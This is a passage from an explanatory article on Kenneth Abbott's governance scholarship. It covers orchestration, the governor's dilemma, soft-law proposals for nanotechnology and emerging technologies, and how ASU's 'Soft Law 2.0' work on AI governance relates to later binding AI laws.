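Capable intermediaries can be scarce where they are most needed. After the war in Kosovo, foreign donors wanted to reconcile its ethnic groups. The local NGOs most willing to help had members from several groups and refused to take sides. Abbott and colleagues report that people on every side despised them for this. The donors could have made the NGOs more acceptable by encouraging them to take sides, but that would have undermined the reconciliation they wanted.

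An orchestrator may still announce the partnership and claim to be acting. Abbott and colleagues acknowledge that orchestration can turn into such "whitewashing". But they argue that, unless delegation is possible, orchestration should be compared with no governance at all, and that even fairly ineffective orchestration may be the best option available.

Orchestration also makes it harder to say who is responsible. Voters can remove a government that hires a bad contractor, and the government can dismiss the contractor, but neither can dismiss an NGO that the government merely encourages. The WHO used orchestration to build networks that gathered news of disease outbreaks from the internet, although some member states wanted to remain the only official source. The networks had already proved useful against SARS, a respiratory disease that spread in 2003, by the time governments became aware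 of them, and states then approved them. This helped public health, but an organization with worse aims could avoid oversight in the same way.

Abbott and colleagues answer that accountability through delegation is often fictitious, because the chain from voters to agents can be very long. They add that orchestrators and intermediaries depend on one another, so neither can easily act alone. This gives the partners some protection from each other but does little for outsiders, such as workers in a factory certified by a weak scheme.

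### The governor's dilemma

Orchestration theory covers only intermediaries that broadly share the governor's goals. Abbott and Snidal worked with David Levi-Faur, a scholar of regulation, on a broader regulator-intermediary-target (RIT) model. The model, which has its own chapter in *The Spectrum of International Institutions*, covers any regulatory intermediary, including one with interests of its own. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for instance, banks that issued mortgage securities paid the credit-rating agencies that rated those securities.

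An intermediary that starts out loyal may not stay loyal. After the European Union created its single market in 1992, governments helped domestic banks merge and expand abroad so that foreign rivals could not take them over. The banks grew and came to depend less on their home markets. In the early 2010s, many of the largest banks lobbied to move banking supervision from national governments to the European level.

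Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl called the general problem the "governor's dilemma" in a 2018 discussion paper and a 2020 book. A competent intermediary is hard to control because its skills, contacts or followers give it power of its own. Tight control makes it less competent because it can no longer use its own judgment and may lose the trust of the people it deals with.

The Global Governance Programme at the European University Institute gives the example of Iraq, whose government relied on friendly militias to fight the Islamic State. When the Islamic State took Mosul in June 2014, much of the Iraqi army in the north collapsed. The militias had motivated fighters and their own commanders, and several had Iranian support. These advantages let them fight when the army could not, but also made them hard for the government to command. Parliament made them part of the armed forces in 2016,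 yet some still answered mainly to their own leaders.

A governor can grant an intermediary authority or enlist one that already has some, and can then either command it or give it discretion. In delegation, the governor grants authority and commands the intermediary. In trusteeship, it grants authority and then gives the intermediary discretion, as governments do with independent central banks. In co-optation, it enlists an intermediary that already has authority and later takes control. British rulers in Sierra Leone, for example, first won over traditional leaders, then suppressed those who refused to cooperate. In orchestration, the governor enlists an intermediary that already has authority and gives it discretion.

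The dilemma is less severe where intermediaries are plentiful, because a governor can replace a disobedient one with another just as capable. The theory is most useful where replacements are scarce, as in Iraq in 2014. It is hard to test, though, because observers tend to judge an intermediary's competence by whether it succeeded.

### Climate change and sustainable development

Abbott applied orchestration most extensively to climate change. In *Strengthening the transnational regime complex for climate change*, he argued that negotiations between states were inadequate and that leading organizations should improve existing private and local schemes. These organizations could link the schemes, support the weaker ones and encourage new ones to fill gaps.

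His 2018 chapter addressed an older debate over whether such schemes need outside help. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom had shown that small communities can manage shared resources without orders from above, and she had called for many small-scale climate efforts. Abbott agreed that many climate schemes had organized themselves but found that others had begun with a sponsor. In 2005 Ken Livingstone, then mayor of London, convened 18 large cities to work on emissions. Their network became C40 Cities, which later received money from the World Bank.

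The UN's system of voluntary climate pledges was orchestrated from the start. The Secretary-General invited companies, cities and NGOs to make pledges at a summit in 2014. Later that year, officials opened an online registry, which listed more than 12,500 pledges by the time Abbott wrote. Governments endorsed the system at the 2015 Paris conference and named two "champions" to promote it. A program that began the following year required participating schemes to register and to report their progress, and publicized those that did well.

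Abbott's evidence shows who convened whom, and it supports his point that self-organization is only part of the explanation. It does not establish how much orchestration reduced emissions, since some companies and cities would have made the same cuts without a registry. Abbott also criticized organizers for not always enforcing their criteria and for preferring measurable, achievable goals, which favored familiar methods over experiments. He thought climate orchestration had fallen short of what the agreed goals required, but he recommended more of it because he saw no prospect of mandatory rules.

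### Whole fields of overlapping bodies

With Benjamin Faude, his co-author on low-cost institutions and resilience, Abbott turned from single partnerships to whole fields such as health and climate. Political scientists already used the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping treaties and formal organizations with none clearly in charge. Abbott and Faude thought this left out too much, since partnerships between public and private bodies had grown from 63 to 435 over roughly three decades, and networks of government agencies from 25 to 141. They used the term "hybrid institutional complexes" for the mixtures of these newer bodies with treaties and formal organizations.

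They expected these mixtures to suffer less from conflicting rules than regime complexes do, because different kinds of bodies tend to do different jobs. In global health, the WHO declares emergencies and advises governments, Gavi (a public-private partnership) pays for vaccines, and Médecins Sans Frontières treats patients. They also expected an informal ranking, in which private schemes usually defer to treaties. For example, many private carbon offset schemes adopted the rules of the UN's offset program.

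Abbott and Faude presented these claims as conjectures, with examples but no systematic test. They wrote that Covid-19 had exposed serious failings but that the division of labor had almost certainly helped. Nobody can check whether it helped without a comparable pandemic under a simpler system. Different kinds of bodies also do not always divide the work peacefully. On internet policy, for example, Western governments favor bodies in which companies and civil society have a say, while China and Russia want states in control.

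They also accepted that soft arrangements can make binding ones harder to obtain. A company may join a voluntary scheme partly to reduce political pressure for a law. This weakens the earlier defense of orchestration, that even a fairly ineffective scheme is better than no governance. If a voluntary standard for factories delays a safety law by ten years, workers may be worse off than they would have been without the standard.

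## Nanotechnology, new technologies and the link to AI

A government can also be late with a safety law because nobody yet knows what it should forbid. Abbott worked on this problem with Gary Marchant, who directs ASU's Center for Law, Science and Innovation. Their main subject was nanotechnology, which uses materials roughly one to 100 nanometers across (a nanometer is a billionth of a meter). According to ASU, from 2007 to 2012 they held a Department of Energy grant for work on coordinating nanotechnology rules between countries, together with Douglas Sylvester, another ASU law professor, and Elizabeth Corley, a public policy scholar.

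Marchant uses the term "pacing problem" for the gap when technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Before an agency can restrict a product, it has to study the hazard, draft a rule and often defend that rule in court. By then, companies may have moved on to something else. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant argued that waiting for legislation is irresponsible. He wrote that guidelines, private standards and codes of conduct can fill the gap because people can try them and abandon the ones that fail.

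### A framework convention for nanotechnology (2006)

Abbott's first proposal with Marchant was a treaty. *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?* (2006), which they wrote with Sylvester, called for a framework convention, the kind of treaty governments had used to begin protecting the ozone layer. Regulators knew too little about nanomaterials to set exposure limits or ban particular products, but governments could still agree on a procedure for doing so later.

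The convention would have created a regular conference of member governments with power to add detailed protocols as evidence came in. A scientific committee, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, would have assessed the risks. Governments would have reported on their own regulations and overseen a common safety program for companies.

Abbott and his colleagues preferred this to separate national rules because they feared another trade dispute like the one over genetically modified food. They also doubted that the public would trust purely voluntary controls and thought an accident would leave no time to build new institutions.

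Their main evidence against relying on private bodies was ICANN, the nonprofit organization that coordinates internet addresses. Critics accused it of secrecy and of making public policy without authority. Abbott and his two colleagues concluded that a private body lacks the legitimacy to regulate a new technology, and they expected a government-run institution to absorb or largely replace ICANN. Instead, the United States gave up its contract with ICANN in 2016, and ICANN still does the job as a private organization. Governments advise it, but its survival suggests that a private body can last longer without full government backing than Abbott and his colleagues believed.

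Abbott and his co-authors admitted that a framework convention does little to change behavior in the short term. They also cited two advisers on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, who warned that this approach could cause delay and let political pressure fade. But they expected nanotechnology to be easier than climate change, because most rules would apply to future products. Governments would not have to shut down old industries or decide who was to blame for past damage.

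This argument also weakens the case for the proposal. Governments had strengthened the ozone rules as the scientific evidence of harm grew, but nanotechnology had caused, in the authors' words, "no obvious problems to date". A treaty is easier to negotiate when it places little burden on anyone, but governments then have little reason to begin negotiations.

Abbott and colleagues published another version in 2008 with two replies. Lynn Bergeson, a Washington lawyer who specializes in chemicals, thought the question might be when to pursue a convention, not whether to. David Rejeski, who directed a research project on nanotechnology at the Wilson Center, liked the idea but worried about competition and government inaction. Governments never negotiated the treaty.

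### A voluntary safety mark (2010)

The next proposal was more modest and mainly for the United States. In *A New Soft Law Approach to Nanotechnology Oversight* (2010), Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott explained why ordinary regulation would probably fail. To restrict a chemical under the law of the time, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to find an "unreasonable risk". Some animal studies had found nanomaterials toxic and others had not. Scientists had no method for predicting which nanomaterials would be toxic, and a small change in size or coating could make a large difference.

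Nanotechnology also had no agreed definition. A rule covering everything that contained nanomaterials would burden harmless products and exempt conventional ones that might be more dangerous. The policy expert Terry Davies had compared regulating by size to regulating everything that is blue.

Marchant and colleagues therefore recommended starting with voluntary reporting, then moving to self-regulation, and adding binding rules where evidence showed a need. The EPA had already tried voluntary reporting in 2008, with poor results. Of the hundreds, perhaps thousands, of American companies making nanotechnology products, only 29 signed up for the basic program and four for the one that involved new testing. According to slides by Diana Bowman (2018), an ASU law professor, companies left out about 90 percent of the nanoscale materials likely to be on sale. A company that reported gained almost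 nothing and drew the attention of regulators, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers.

The new scheme would have offered companies a "Tested NT" mark to put on their products. To earn it, a company would have to disclose what it knew about the product, including business secrets, and run at least one toxicity test from an approved list. The maker of a spray, for example, might have animals inhale it. The company would also have to agree on safety practices with a federal agency and watch for harm after the product went on sale.

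In the Tested NT scheme, companies would test and certify their own products under government supervision. This was risky, as the article's discussion of TRUSTe shows. TRUSTe, a privacy seal for websites, also let companies certify themselves, and one survey reported that sites with the seal were 50 percent more likely to violate privacy norms than sites without it. Tested NT had better safeguards, since test data would be public and the government could punish fraud.

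Marchant and colleagues admitted that the cost would keep many small companies out and that a single harmful product with the mark could ruin its reputation. They also expected companies to hold back products with doubtful test results. They thought the mark would at first appear mostly on uncontroversial products and that this would help build trust. But buyers would then have the least information about the products that gave them most reason to worry. The federal government did not adopt the scheme.

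### A treaty for all emerging technologies (2011)

Writing alone this time, Abbott returned to treaties in a book that Marchant co-edited on the pacing problem. In *An International Framework Agreement on Scientific and Technological Innovation and Regulation*, Abbott (2011) proposed a treaty he called FASTIR, an acronym chosen to suggest speed. It would have covered nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotics, information technology and future inventions.

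FASTIR would have coordinated national regulators, because Abbott did not want an international body to regulate products directly. The world has no legislature and no equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, and states usually make treaties and custom slowly. Abbott saw a prisoner's dilemma of the kind he had described in 1989, because each government is tempted to regulate lightly so that its own companies get ahead.

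The treaty would have worked at several levels. Its member governments would meet in a conference that could make some decisions by vote, which is faster than negotiating a new treaty. National agencies would share early information about new products directly with one another and compare their assessments. Scientists, companies, workers and consumers would sit on advisory bodies. The treaty's staff would also support good voluntary codes, a form of orchestration. Abbott's examples of such codes included the Responsible NanoCode, which an industry association had written with Britain's Royal Society and an investment firm.

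Abbott also considered which existing organization should host the treaty. UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, had more than 190 members, but it concentrated on ethics, culture and the needs of developing countries. He preferred the OECD, which had a large expert staff and some 200 specialized committees. However, China, India and Brazil were not members, and the OECD had paid more attention to promoting innovation than to controlling risks.

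He conceded that negotiations might be too expensive or meet strong resistance, in which case governments could settle for a nonbinding declaration. He also saw a substantial risk of overlap or conflict with environmental treaties. A more basic difficulty is that governments would have to finish a very broad treaty before they could use its faster procedures, so the pacing problem would delay the treaty itself.

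Coordination can also spread mistakes. Abbott's model for cooperation between agencies was the Basel Committee, through which banking supervisors agree on how much capital banks should hold. He acknowledged that the 2008 financial crisis had exposed deficiencies in its guidelines and that their wide adoption may have broadened the crisis. He took this as proof of such networks' power, but it is equally a reason to let countries try different rules while nobody knows which are right.

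Governments have not negotiated FASTIR either. The OECD did adopt principles for AI in 2019, but they are not binding.

### Eleven voluntary programs (2012)

In *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology*, Abbott, Marchant and Corley (2012) reviewed eleven voluntary programs for regulating nanotechnology in the United States, in the European Union and across borders. They found a mixed record. Many programs required little of participants, few actively helped them carry out their commitments, and none did much monitoring or gave companies strong reasons to comply.

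Abbott and colleagues still recommended more soft law, provided it was better designed. They asked governments, industry groups and research bodies to strengthen the existing programs and create more effective ones. Abbott and Snidal had found this kind of support lacking in private labor and environmental schemes. However, the review provides only weak evidence for the recommendation, because none of the eleven programs had the monitoring and incentives that Abbott and colleagues thought necessary.

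Marchant later wrote for the ASU College of Law that companies' uptake of such programs had been "quite limited", and he looked to insurers and the fear of lawsuits to push more of them to join.

Binding rules had meanwhile advanced a little. The EPA required makers of carbon nanotubes to report new products and uses before selling them, and the European Union adopted labeling and safety requirements for nanomaterials in cosmetics. In his 2021 article, Marchant wrote that the United States still had no "nano-specific hard law". This is fair if he meant legislation, since Bowman had found in 2018 that only the European Union and New Zealand had passed nano-specific laws, but the EPA's reporting rules were also binding.

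### Two meanings of soft law

Marchant and Abbott have not always meant the same thing by soft law. The nanotechnology convention of 2006 would probably have begun as soft law in Abbott and Snidal's sense, which includes binding but vague treaties. It would not fit easily among the examples in Marchant's (2019) *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, such as private standards, codes of conduct and certification programs.

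When Abbott and Marchant wrote together in 2012, they said the term's definition was contested and used the term to mean nonbinding norms and ways of implementing them. For that work, Abbott accepted a meaning close to Marchant's. ASU's later work on AI uses Marchant's definition.

### ASU's project on AI

Abbott did not write that work. The Sandra Day O'Connor College of Law lists his publications through 2024, and none of the titles is about AI. His 2011 chapter deals with robotics and information technology but does not discuss AI by name. In the summary of their conference paper on resilience, Abbott and Faude mention AI only as one of several new problems for international cooperation, along with climate change, health and finance.

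Marchant led the AI project with Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a policy researcher at ASU. The Charles Koch Foundation funded it, according to Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael's (2021) introduction to a journal issue that came out of the project. The researchers looked for AI soft law published by the end of 2019 and found 634 programs, the earliest from 2001. More than half were recommendations or strategies, and a quarter were statements of principles.

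In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Gutierrez and Marchant report that about 90 percent of the programs dated from 2017 to 2019. The public sector had created 36 percent of them, which surprised Marchant, since people usually associate soft law with companies and other private groups. Only about 30 percent of the programs publicly mentioned any means of enforcement or implementation. This figure is a rough guide to how seriously organizations took their own rules, since some may have had procedures they did not publish and others may have announced measures they never carried out. The database ends almost three years before the release of ChatGPT, so it describes an early period in AI governance.

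Marchant called unenforceability the "Achilles' heel" of soft law and accepted that some organizations use it to look responsible without changing anything. The project proposed "Soft Law 2.0" in response. *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, recommends building incentives and means of implementation into each program from the start. An organization might train its staff, set aside a budget, put a senior person in charge or pay an outsider to check compliance. Marchant and Gutierrez (2023) used the same name for their approach to AI in a law journal article, *Soft Law 2.0*.

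The incentives to comply can be substantial. Top academic journals publish stem cell research only from scientists who show that they follow agreed standards. An insurer can refuse to cover a company that ignores a safety code. If a company publicly promises to follow a code and then breaks it, the Federal Trade Commission can treat the promise as a deceptive business practice.

This is a better answer than asking for good faith, but much of the pressure comes from hard law. An insurer cares about a safety code largely because a court might make the insured company pay for an injury. Video game publishers, another of the project's examples, set up their rating system to keep the government from intervening. Soft Law 2.0 should therefore work best where binding law, or a believable threat of it, already exists. Marchant also acknowledged that AI companies would be harder to persuade when a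 guideline would reduce their profits, as a rule against manipulating users might.

### Abbott's ideas in AI governance

One of Abbott's ideas reached AI governance through Marchant. In his 2019 paper, Marchant wrote that soft law can gradually "harden" into regulation, citing a 2008 article on nanotechnology that he wrote with Sylvester and Abbott. His example, a 2018 California resolution expressing support for a set of AI principles, was weak evidence of hardening because it did not require anyone to follow them.

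The OECD article also uses a diagram called the governance triangle to show whether governments, the private sector or nonprofits led the AI programs, alone or together. The seven possible combinations match the seven zones of Abbott and Snidal's triangle, although the article does not credit them. In the United States, governments and companies each led just under a quarter of the programs on their own, whereas in Europe governments led about half and companies hardly any. The diagram does not show whether the groups running a scheme have the independence and expertise to make it work, a question Abbott and Snidal also consider.

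Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach proposed a committee that more loosely resembles Abbott's orchestrators. It would track AI programs, point out gaps and bring the parties together, but would have no power to command. Marchant compared it to an orchestra conductor but did not attribute the idea to Abbott.

Walter Johnson and Diana Bowman, writing in the journal issue that Gutierrez and colleagues introduced, compared framework conventions for AI with other international instruments and concluded that standards were more promising. In 2024 the Council of Europe opened a framework convention on AI for signature. It binds its parties to general principles and sets up a conference of the parties, much as Abbott had recommended for emerging technologies. Diplomats were using framework conventions long before he wrote about them, so the similarity is not evidence of his influence.

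Marchant predicted in 2019 that there would be no comprehensive regulation of AI "for some time", but the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since passed binding laws for developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. California's took effect in January 2026, and the other two will take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).
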